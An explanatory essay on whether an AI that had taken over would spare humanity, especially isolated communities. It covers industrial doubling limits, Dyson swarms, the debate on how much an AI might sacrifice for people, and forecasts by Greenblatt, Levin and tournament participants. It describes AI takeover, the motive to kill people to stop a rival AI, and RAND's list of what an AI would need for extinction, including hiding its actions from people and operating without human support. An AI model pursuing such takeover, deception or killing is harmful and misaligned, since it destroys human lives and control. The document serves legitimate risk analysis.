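Binder argues that economies don't grow faster today mainly because new factories would have nobody to work in them. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would still take time to reach full speed, because the economy would start with few robots and few of the tools for making them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

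Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that standard models assume nobody can manufacture workers. His own figure assumes an AI that can do all the work humans do, and nobody has yet run an economy like that. But a takeover would make another of his assumptions more plausible, because an indifferent AI would not spend output on homes or holidays for people.

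New designs might allow much faster growth. In Part 4 of the series, Binder looks at how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it produces that energy in ten days. Even if energy were the only constraint, a supply of such panels could not double much faster than once a week. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades.

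Binder instead designs a plastic solar film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy needed to build factories, and delays in construction and transport, he finds the shortest possible doubling time is between ten days and a month.

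That is a limit for the energy system, not a forecast for all of industry. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also accepts that robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains, might take longer to double.

The next table assumes that data centres are using 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at the start of 2030, as the IEA projects, and that this figure then doubles at regular intervals.

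| Time per doubling | Heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Power use equals solar output from all land | Heat equals all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 5 years (today's pace) | 2094 | 2105 | 2126 |
| 2 years | 2057 | 2061 | 2070 |
| 1 year | 2043 | 2046 | 2050 |
| 1 month | early 2031 | spring 2031 | autumn 2031 |
| 10 days | May 2030 | June 2030 | July 2030 |

In the heat columns, each unit of electricity is assumed to add one unit of heat. If the electricity came from fusion plants with turbines, heat would reach those levels about one and a half doublings sooner.

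### What would slow it down

Power grids and chip factories already hold AI back. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA blames delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own gas plant, but IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that AI data centres' sudden swings in demand can push these plants to their technical limits. Batteries help, but they also have to be manufactured.

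Robots are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts production of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. The current supply of one component, a high-precision gear called a reducer, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. At the present pace, production would reach that limit in 2028, but Epoch AI expects the supply of reducers to grow.

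Ore supplies would limit growth later. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its cost would not slow growth much. But his thin solar panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, about 11 doublings from the power use of data centres in 2025. Iodine can also come from seawater, and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts.

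Binder's automated economy still doubles in well under two years when he includes construction time. Regulation might slow growth more, although he expects some country would always allow the growth. After a takeover, no government could enforce regulation.

Oil would run short once the economy had grown several times larger. Coal and gas would last longer, and an indifferent AI would not stop burning them to protect the climate. Fossil fuels now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If their use doubled every year and half of the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would pass twice the pre-industrial level in the sixth year. If all other energy use also doubled every year, waste heat would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in the sixth year too.

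All these limits could delay the AI by years or decades, but a late start would not slow the final stage. At one doubling a year, solar panels would still spread from 6 per cent of the world's land to all of it in four years.

### Data centres in orbit

An AI could avoid much of the heating, and leave more land alone, if it put its computers in space. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a plan by Elon Musk's company SpaceX to launch a million satellites that would serve as data centres. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX must launch the first by 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres. Critics worry about collisions, damage to astronomy, and the effects on the atmosphere of old satellites falling back to Earth.

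EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) describes plans for a first deployment of one gigawatt in orbit, less than 2 per cent of the average power data centres used in 2025. To match that average, a million satellites would each have to use about 55 kilowatts.

In some orbits a satellite's solar panels are always in sunlight, but cooling computers there is hard because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu point out that computers in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it, and that gigawatts of computing would need several square kilometres of radiators. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so one gigawatt would need more than a square kilometre of radiator even under ideal conditions.

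According to Zhu and Zhu, the main advantage of the satellites is that their heat stays away from the Earth, though each one has to run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. The benefit also depends on using the power in orbit, because if the AI beamed it down to factories on the ground, those factories would release the heat on Earth.

Cheap energy in orbit could therefore spare some of the Earth's land, but how much would depend on how far the AI's industry on the ground had grown before launches became cheap. If launches became cheap after that industry had doubled only five times, solar panels for its data centres would cover an area about the size of Denmark, and later growth could take place in orbit. If they became cheap after 15 doublings, panels would already cover nearly a third of the world's land.

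Even if the AI gained access to space early, it might still take the remaining land. Zhu and Zhu describe the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency lowers costs and so increases total demand. Cheap energy in orbit might likewise lead an AI with an open-ended goal to expand both in space and on the ground.

### A swarm of solar collectors

A far larger project would be a Dyson shell, a swarm of separate solar collectors around the sun. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how machines might build one by taking apart Mercury. The first collectors would power more mining, which would supply material for more collectors. The job would take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four, and the finished swarm would intercept nearly all of the sun's light.

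Sunlight on Earth would barely change during the first 27 years. It would fall by a few per cent in the twenty-eighth, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three years. Farmers would see almost nothing wrong with their harvests until the swarm was nearly finished.

Without sunlight, plants would stop growing and crops would fail. The Earth might also freeze, depending on where the swarm sent its waste heat. The swarm would eventually radiate the energy it collected as infrared, and some of that could warm the Earth, but plants cannot live on infrared.

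The AI could leave a gap for the Earth's light. Yudkowsky's estimate of the cost, 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output, covers only the spot between the sun and the Earth at a single moment. Because the Earth moves, a fixed gap would have to follow its whole orbit. At the Earth's distance from the sun, d, the gap would be a band 2r wide and 2πd long, where r is the Earth's radius. As a share of the whole sphere, that is

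(2r × 2πd) / 4πd² = r / d

or about 4 parts in 100,000. This is nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, and would turn the $77 in his comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune into about $7 million.

Even this is too low for a swarm as close to the sun as Mercury. Seen from Earth, the sun is a disc, so a collector near Mercury's orbit could block part of it without being directly between the centres of the sun and the Earth. The AI would have to leave a larger gap to keep the whole disc visible.

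| Type of gap | Share of sunlight given up, collectors at the Earth's distance | Share given up, collectors at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with the Earth | 4.5 in ten billion | about 14 in a million |
| Fixed band along the Earth's whole orbit | about 4 in 100,000 | about 7 in 1,000 |

A moving gap would let the AI collect more sunlight but would take more work. Each collector would have to turn edge-on whenever it was about to shade the Earth, and the AI would have to keep this up for as long as the swarm existed. Broken collectors that drifted into the gap would dim the sunlight reaching the Earth.

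### Which resource would fail first

Sunlight would probably be the last shared resource to fail, because a swarm would come so late. Which resource failed first would depend on how people lived and how the AI got its power.

A city dweller who doesn't use digital systems would probably be affected first by a shortage of materials, while there was still plenty of land. Binder expects investors in the early years of a boom to outbid everyone else for machinery, which would push up the prices of physical goods. After a takeover, an AI could keep the steel and copper for itself. The pumps that supply her water would then lack spare parts, and the farms that feed her would lack new machinery.

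If growth was slow, an off-grid household would also run short of materials before it lost its land, because it could not replace its batteries and solar panels as they wore out. If AI-run industry doubled every year, the household might lose its land first. Solar panels typically last about 25 years, and an AI that began such growth in 2030 could need all the world's land within 16 years.

A largely self-sufficient farming community can manage without most manufactured goods, but it needs land and a stable climate. It would lose its land first if the AI relied on solar panels on the ground. If the AI used fossil fuels, fusion or power beamed from space, the community would probably lose its stable climate first, since a few degrees of warming could ruin harvests long before the heat made the area unliveable.

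Most uncontacted peoples live in rainforest, where cloud reduces solar output, so mining may threaten their land more than solar farms would. Binder's solar power system would need about 260 million tonnes of nickel to supply 1,000 terawatts, more than the 140 million tonnes in the world's known reserves. The Hongana Manyawa of Halmahera, whose forest lies over nickel deposits, could lose their land to mines well before the AI ran out of places for solar panels. Peoples whose forests have no useful ore and no river worth damming would probably lose their stable climate before they lost their land.

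## Whether slight concern for people would be enough

An AI powerful enough to use up the Earth's land and sunlight could keep people alive while giving up very little. Slight concern might then be enough to save them, just as someone who would never give up a holiday for a beetle might still step around one on a path. This is the strongest reply to the resource view, because it accepts that an indifferent AI would ruin everyone and disputes only that an AI would be completely indifferent.

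### The price of sparing people

In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Nearly all of that gain comes from speed, because keeping the Earth liveable would mean expanding industry more slowly for a while. Christiano guessed that this would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths after a takeover, thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

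A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away, and anything that left the Earth today, even at the speed of light, could reach only those now within about 16.5 billion light years. There are roughly 20 billion of them. For each year that an AI waits, the radius of this reachable region shrinks by about one light year. A sphere of radius R has a volume of 4πR³/3, and the outer layer that the AI loses in a year has a volume of about 4πR², so the share it loses is

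4πR² ÷ (4πR³/3) = 3/R

With R at 16.5 billion, a year's delay means losing about 1 part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay about 1 part in 66 billion.

An AI that starts expanding a month late ends up with almost the same total resources, a month later, even if its industry doubles every month. The delay leaves its industry half as large on any given date while the doubling lasts, but the doubling ends once the AI has reached everything it can reach.

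The AI would lose far less by leaving people the things they use than it would from the delay. The delay would lose it one part in 66 billion of 20 billion galaxies, which is about a third of a galaxy, or roughly 30 billion stars, while letting people keep the sun would lose it one star. Greenblatt therefore treats the delay as almost the whole loss.

An AI might also have to stop the people it spared from building a rival. Soares thinks killing them sounds easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman, another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, replies that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body.

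Christiano compares the resources an AI would give up to spare people with what people already spend on things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt's forecast assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over. Each figure is his own judgement, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

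He begins with industrial expansion. He sees an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent.

Greenblatt raises this estimate a little for two reasons. First, there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care enough about people to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to sparing them, which would overcome most obstacles. He therefore lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 15, and the result becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. Second, the AIs might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

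He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die on average. Expected deaths, meaning the average over all outcomes weighted by how likely each is, are then

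0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

That is about 4 billion people. This is an average of cases where everyone dies and cases where hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

Much of the 85 per cent comes from the possibility that distant civilisations care about people and would reward an AI for sparing them. These could be aliens that the AI later meets, or aliens it never contacts but whose wishes it can predict. In the discussion beneath Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt attributes very roughly 60 per cent of his confidence in small motives to such trade, and gives only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people by themselves.

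The forecast is much worse for anyone who finds that idea far-fetched. Replacing 85 per cent with 35 makes the first step 0.35 × 0.80, or 28 per cent, and industry would then probably kill most people. After the discussion, Greenblatt raised his own estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent.

### Whether an AI would care at all

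Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general. The concern would have to survive while the AI became far more capable and reconsidered its goals. Arguably, developers who could achieve that could probably have prevented the takeover.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI's small preference for preserving people would interact with its other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter them to suit its other tastes. The AI could also misinterpret what it was supposed to care about. If it wanted people to get what they wish for, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. If it counted all living things as people, it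 might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. The article presents these cases as illustrations rather than predictions.

Christiano replies that humans are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, and that they care a little about weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so he sees no reason to expect them to be far less kind than humans. He can imagine arguments that would lower the chance of slight concern to 50 per cent, but not to 10 per cent. He also thinks the danger of misguided help is exaggerated, because someone who tries to help an animal and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else.

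Soares doubts that people would simply do what a weaker species wanted. He thinks that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach it the value of friendship, whether or not it had asked. But he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them.

Humans have protected some animals and wiped out others, and one species is a small sample. Today's models treat people considerately in most conversations, but Soares's claim is about how much of that consideration would remain after an AI had become vastly more capable, which nobody has observed. The evidence doesn't support a confident forecast in either direction.

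Yudkowsky and Soares also think the possibility of survival gets too much attention. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares building superintelligence to drinking poison. A brilliant doctor might save the drinker's life but leave them paralysed, and that would be no reason to drink it. Greenblatt largely agrees about the practical lesson, because people would lose control of their future even if most of them lived. But someone asking whether a remote village would survive still needs to know how likely survival is.

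### What a slight preference buys

A commenter on LessWrong, a site where people debate AI risk, argues that an AI could care about people and still devote no resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples.

Suppose an AI gives each galaxy a value of 1 and people's survival a value of 0.001. If sparing people delayed it by a month, it would lose about a third of a galaxy, giving up about 0.3 to gain 0.001. This AI prefers a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but it lets them die, as Theorem 3 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model would predict.

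Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would not spare anyone, but says he means a different kind of caring. The AI he has in mind would spend a certain share of its resources on people, however rich it became. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, which is far more than the delay would cost. With a year's delay costing 1 part in 5.5 billion, different shares would pay for the following delays:

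| Share of resources the AI would give up for people | Longest delay this would pay for |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6½ months |
| 1 in a billion | 5½ years |

An AI willing to give up a billionth, the top of Christiano's range, could therefore wait for years, but one willing to give up only a trillionth, the bottom of the range, could wait less than a week.

The commenter doubts that a superintelligence would care in Greenblatt's sense. People often respond to small and vast problems in much the same way, and the commenter thinks this habit would make a mind worse at many tasks. Greenblatt answers that an AI's motives could concern more than how matter ends up arranged. Even people who try to do as much good as possible would mostly refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

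Slight concern for people could be enough if it works like a rule against killing, because the AI then never has to compare people with galaxies. It would not be enough if the AI only ranks final results. How the concern works may therefore matter more than how strong it is, since a weak rule against killing could save people when a stronger liking for them would not.

Another commenter points out that the AI might care just as much about many other things, and people would then have to share what it gave away. Suppose an AI set aside a billionth of its resources for minor causes and divided it equally among a thousand of them. People would get a trillionth of the AI's resources, enough for a delay of two days.

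### What could raise the price

These sums are for a patient AI. An AI that valued results a tenth less for each year it had to wait would lose nearly 1 per cent of everything it hoped for if it waited a month, more than 500 million times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and more reason to accept a deal from people now.

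Competition between AIs could make even a patient one hurry. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one pauses for a month to protect people. If industry doubles once a year, the other ends up only 6 per cent larger. If industry doubles every ten days, Binder's lower limit on the doubling time of an energy system, the other ends up eight times as large and may be able to take everything. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but each would need to trust the other or be able to check that it had paused.

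Soares does not expect long struggles between AIs, because he thinks one would quickly gain a decisive lead. On this point his view is more hopeful for people, since an AI without rivals could wait without being overtaken.

An AI might also never get round to saving anyone. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. A building firm might be willing to pay $5 to save a rare orchid but bulldoze it because checking for orchids was nobody's job. He thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI that was planning a huge industrial expansion. If it did happen, a village that appeared in few records would be among the easiest places to overlook.

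### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

In 2026 Levin, a contributor to LessWrong, argued that outcomes in which around half of humanity dies are much less likely than either very few deaths or extinction. Levin's forecast covers every future with superintelligence, whether or not there is a takeover:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |
| It kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
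| It kills everyone, or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin puts expected deaths, given a takeover, at about 89 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 50. The figure matches a calculation that counts only the last two rows as takeovers and assumes that half of humanity dies in the middle one:

(29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89

This sum excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody, but Greenblatt's includes them, so the two forecasts may be closer than the figures of 89 and 50 make them appear.

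Levin's first argument is that people would fight back before an AI's industry made the oceans boil, so the AI would have to defeat them first. To kill billions only by accident, it would need to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to mind when its factories killed them later. Levin thinks that combination is unlikely.

The second argument is that systems that protect people tend to work until they fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army can shield civilians until it loses. Levin compares the result to air accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

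The comparison with air accidents works less well for disconnected people. Passengers on an aeroplane all hit the ground together, but if hospitals, power grids and factories failed and the AI did nothing else, many city dwellers might die while most people in self-sufficient farming communities lived. Partial survival is more likely than the comparison suggests because people live in such different ways. But a change in climate affects everyone, and Levin points out that an AI could remake the climate in many ways that would kill people without destroying its electronics.

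Levin also questions whether an AI would weigh its gains and losses so carefully. Levin says that when today's models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a disturbed or malicious character. A superintelligence that behaved like this might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so, so people would not be protected by how little it would lose by sparing them. This is a weakness in arguments that rely on such a calculation, though a system so easily confused might also struggle to take over the world.

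### Saving lives without saving a way of life

If an AI decided to spare people, the most efficient way might be to move them into shelters. In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt describes an AI that expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters. It then pauses while it moves everyone in, and resumes expanding while conditions outside become unliveable.

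A well-run shelter might resemble an ordinary flat to a city dweller, but the farmers in the remote valley would lose their fields, animals and wells. They would also depend completely on digital systems, because machines would supply their air, water and food.

An AI that relocated people might leave behind those who live apart from digital systems. To move 8 billion people in a month, it would have to carry about 270 million a day, roughly 20 times as many as airlines carry now. It could start early, but scattered communities would still take the most effort per person. The Mashco Piro, who avoid outsiders, might be among the last people it found. The AI would lose the equivalent of about a billion stars for each extra day it searched, so one with very slight concern for people might stop looking.

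Leaving the Earth liveable would slow the AI down, because more of its early growth would have to happen in space. Greenblatt thinks the delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one. Scanning people's brains and storing them as software might take fewer resources than building shelters. He first estimated that this would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, but later said it might save little compared with shelters, because scanning everyone would also take time. People who had never seen a computer could hardly give informed consent to being stored as software.

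An AI might be willing to provide shelters for people but not to preserve the Earth. But if preserving the Earth takes one to three years and providing shelters takes a month, preserving the Earth requires only 12 to 36 times as great a sacrifice. The share of its resources that an AI might give up for people could vary far more, since a thousandth is a billion times as much as a trillionth. Only a small part of that range would be enough for shelters but not for the Earth.

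If an AI saved people's lives but destroyed their way of life, it would probably be because it cared only about their lives. It would then have no reason to use extra resources to preserve fields and forests, however much it was willing to devote to keeping people alive.

| What the AI cares about | Cheapest way to get it | Likely result for the farmers |
|---|---|---|
| That humanity does not die out | Shelter a few thousand people | They die, unless the AI happens to choose them |
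| That nobody alive now dies | Shelter everyone | They live, but lose their valley |
| That human minds continue in some form | Scan everyone's brain | Their bodies die |
| That people can live as they wish | Keep the Earth liveable and leave people their land | They keep their valley |

Only the last kind of concern would fully spare the farmers, and it is the kind the two sides disagree about most. Christiano and Greenblatt think that respecting what existing people want is a fairly natural form of kindness, while *If Anyone Builds It* treats it as one specific outcome among many, which training would probably not produce.

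The AI would lose almost nothing by leaving the valley's land alone. If the valley covers 30 square kilometres, it is about one five-millionth of the world's land, and an industry that doubled every month would make up for the loss in less than a second. Keeping the climate livable for the farmers would require a much larger sacrifice. The AI can build around one valley, but it can't easily keep that valley cool while the rest of the planet heats up. It would have to hold back its industry everywhere, and the delay would be the same whether it did this for 300 people or for 8 billion.

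Disconnected people might therefore do better if the AI also cared about wild animals. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes raises this as a problem, since protecting whales and chimpanzees as well as people would take many more resources. But an AI could not easily move a rainforest into a shelter. To keep the forest's animals living there, it would have to leave the forest standing and keep the climate stable, so the Mashco Piro could stay where they are.

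## Deliberate killing and the survival of isolated communities

So far, the farmers in the remote valley have been in danger because an AI wanted their land or changed their climate. An AI might also kill isolated people on purpose, out of concern about what they or their descendants could one day build. They do seem unlikely targets, since they own little that an AI needs and have no armies, but the disconnection view depends on an AI having no reason at all to seek them out.

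### The fear of a rival AI

People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might match the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this as a reason for an AI to kill people. According to ForkLog, Yudkowsky made the same argument in a podcast interview.

People who could soon build a rival AI, such as AI researchers and chip engineers, have the most to fear from this motive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes the chipmaking supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship. An AI that controlled those companies would face little risk of the farmers or the Mashco Piro building a rival.

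Even if isolated communities posed no threat to an AI, their descendants might. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* says that remote populations would pose no threat as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. Humanity took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first computer chips, but survivors with old textbooks and scrap metal could be much quicker. That possibility might matter to an AI trying to protect something for a million years, though one with plans for the next decade could ignore it.

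Even a tiny risk could matter to such an AI. It would gain by killing the farmers if

p × V > c

where V is everything it hopes to control, p is how much killing them would reduce its chance of losing all of that, and c is what the killing would use up. Suppose V is the 20 billion galaxies within reach, with about 100 billion stars in each, and p is only one in a billion billion. Then p × V is 2,000 stars, vastly more than an AI would need to find and kill one village.

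However, p is the extra safety that the AI would get from killing the farmers instead of watching them, not the chance that their descendants would build a rival if the AI forgot about them. A chip factory is hard to hide, so an AI that already monitored the whole planet could leave the valley alone for centuries and act only if someone started to build one. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from people.

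Slight concern for people could also outweigh the gain. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources to keep the farmers alive would give up 2 billion stars in this example, a million times what it would gain by killing them. This motive would therefore endanger the farmers mainly if the AI were completely indifferent to people, had very long-term plans and could not rely on watching them.

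An AI might also kill for reasons unrelated to its own safety, such as a preference about humans that it acquired in training. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt calls this unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. If this did happen, living in a remote place would offer little protection.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* describes a hypothetical AI that runs a physics experiment, gets a result that upsets its whole understanding of the world, and decides to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Being weak or poor would not protect a village from such an AI.

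### Reasons for an AI not to kill

Mass killing would give people a reason to fight and turn potential helpers into enemies, so an AI that could gain power by persuasion, trade or threats might do better to avoid it. Greenblatt points out that an AI might need human allies for a time, and that killing fewer people could help it keep them.

A weak AI has more reason to kill than a strong one. Christiano suggests that it might carry out threats to make people back down, or might kill because it had no other way to be sure that people could not defeat it. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, especially if many AIs were trying. An AI with only partial control might kill most of humanity to keep what it had, but once it was fully secure, it would gain almost nothing by killing anyone.

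Isolated people are poor targets during such a struggle. An AI trying to force a government to surrender would gain more leverage by threatening the capital than by threatening an uncontacted people. The danger to remote communities would come from weapons whose effects spread beyond their targets.

An AI might also depend on people. AI Impacts notes that the processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and that people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. An AI that killed everyone before it could do this work itself would probably destroy itself too. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI learning to make chips and run its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

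A reader of the AI Impacts essay objects that it makes no real attempt to solve these problems as an AI would, and so overstates them. Both sides agree that an AI would need people for some time, but they disagree about how long. However long that is, the AI would have more reason to spare engineers and electricians than farmers. The people in the valley do nothing to keep a data centre running, so the AI would not need to keep them alive.

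Seizing power can take very little killing. In September 2006 the Thai army overthrew the government without firing a shot. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about threats to humanity, gives a wartime example in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death per 8,000 inhabitants, not counting those killed in the fighting before the raid.

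Generals who seize a country need its people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army, but an AI might not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group of humans could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them. A misaligned AI could use the same kind of workforce for itself. If robots and copies of itself did every job, it would not need the people it ruled.

A nearly bloodless takeover would also not guarantee people's safety afterwards. After the Dutch surrender, the German occupiers and their collaborators deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. Control of the police, railways and population records made this possible. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could likewise cause extinction by any means it chose and over any length of time.

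### The RAND study

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published a RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would want to. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove its own starting hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

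The researchers considered how an AI might use three dangers that already worry people:

| Scenario | Could it kill everyone? | Effect of living in a remote place |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Many people would be far from any explosion, and some farmland would stay usable |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | Communities that cut themselves off would be the main obstacle |
| Deliberate climate change | Yes, if the AI used gases much more potent than carbon dioxide | Nowhere on Earth would be a refuge |

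A catastrophe can kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers concluded that an AI could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Mashco Piro already avoid outsiders, but a farming community that trades a little would have to notice the danger in time and turn visitors away.

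Remoteness would not protect people in the climate scenario. If an AI only sped up ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, people could move to places that were still habitable, perhaps near the poles. But much more potent gases could make the whole planet too hot and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. This is hard to reconcile with the team's hypothesis, because being widely dispersed does not help people when nowhere is habitable.

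According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop.
4. It would have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

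The researchers think the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The last capability matters most to isolated people, because an AI that stopped working when the power stations failed could devastate cities but would never reach remote communities.

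Vermeer also says that none of the study's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of those attacks, but an AI with no wish to kill anyone could still make the Earth uninhabitable with the heat and gases from its industry. The first item on the list is therefore necessary only for deliberate extinction.

The Observatory objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three dangers that RAND chose. Levin makes the related point that destructive power can grow quickly. For thousands of years nobody could destroy a city centre in a moment, but within a few decades of the bombing of Hiroshima people could do it tens of thousands of times over. If an AI's abilities grew in the same way, eight billion scattered people might be no harder for it to reach than one city had been. No AI has yet shown such abilities, so this is speculation, but a study of existing dangers cannot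 rule it out.

### What forecasters thought about remote people

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* stresses how hard it would be to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the tournament's threshold for extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, 99.99994 per cent would have to die.

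Several teams thought remote populations made such an outcome very unlikely. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and put the number of uncontacted people at about 10,000. Another argued that even an AI bent on making paperclips would not search every small island and jungle village for materials. A third compared remote peoples to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because they pose so little threat. That team thought well over 5,000 people lived in places where an AI would have to hunt them down deliberately and would gain nothing by doing so.

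The comparison with raccoons is a good reason to doubt that an AI would hunt the Mashco Piro, but a weaker reason to expect them to survive, because people have wiped out many animals just by clearing their habitat.

The forecasts below are medians. The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, which only some participants answered.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
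| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | Around four times as high |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Superforecasters thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was five to six times as likely as extinction. That fits the argument about remote people, though the figures alone don't show how much weight the forecasters gave it.

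Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, checks the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

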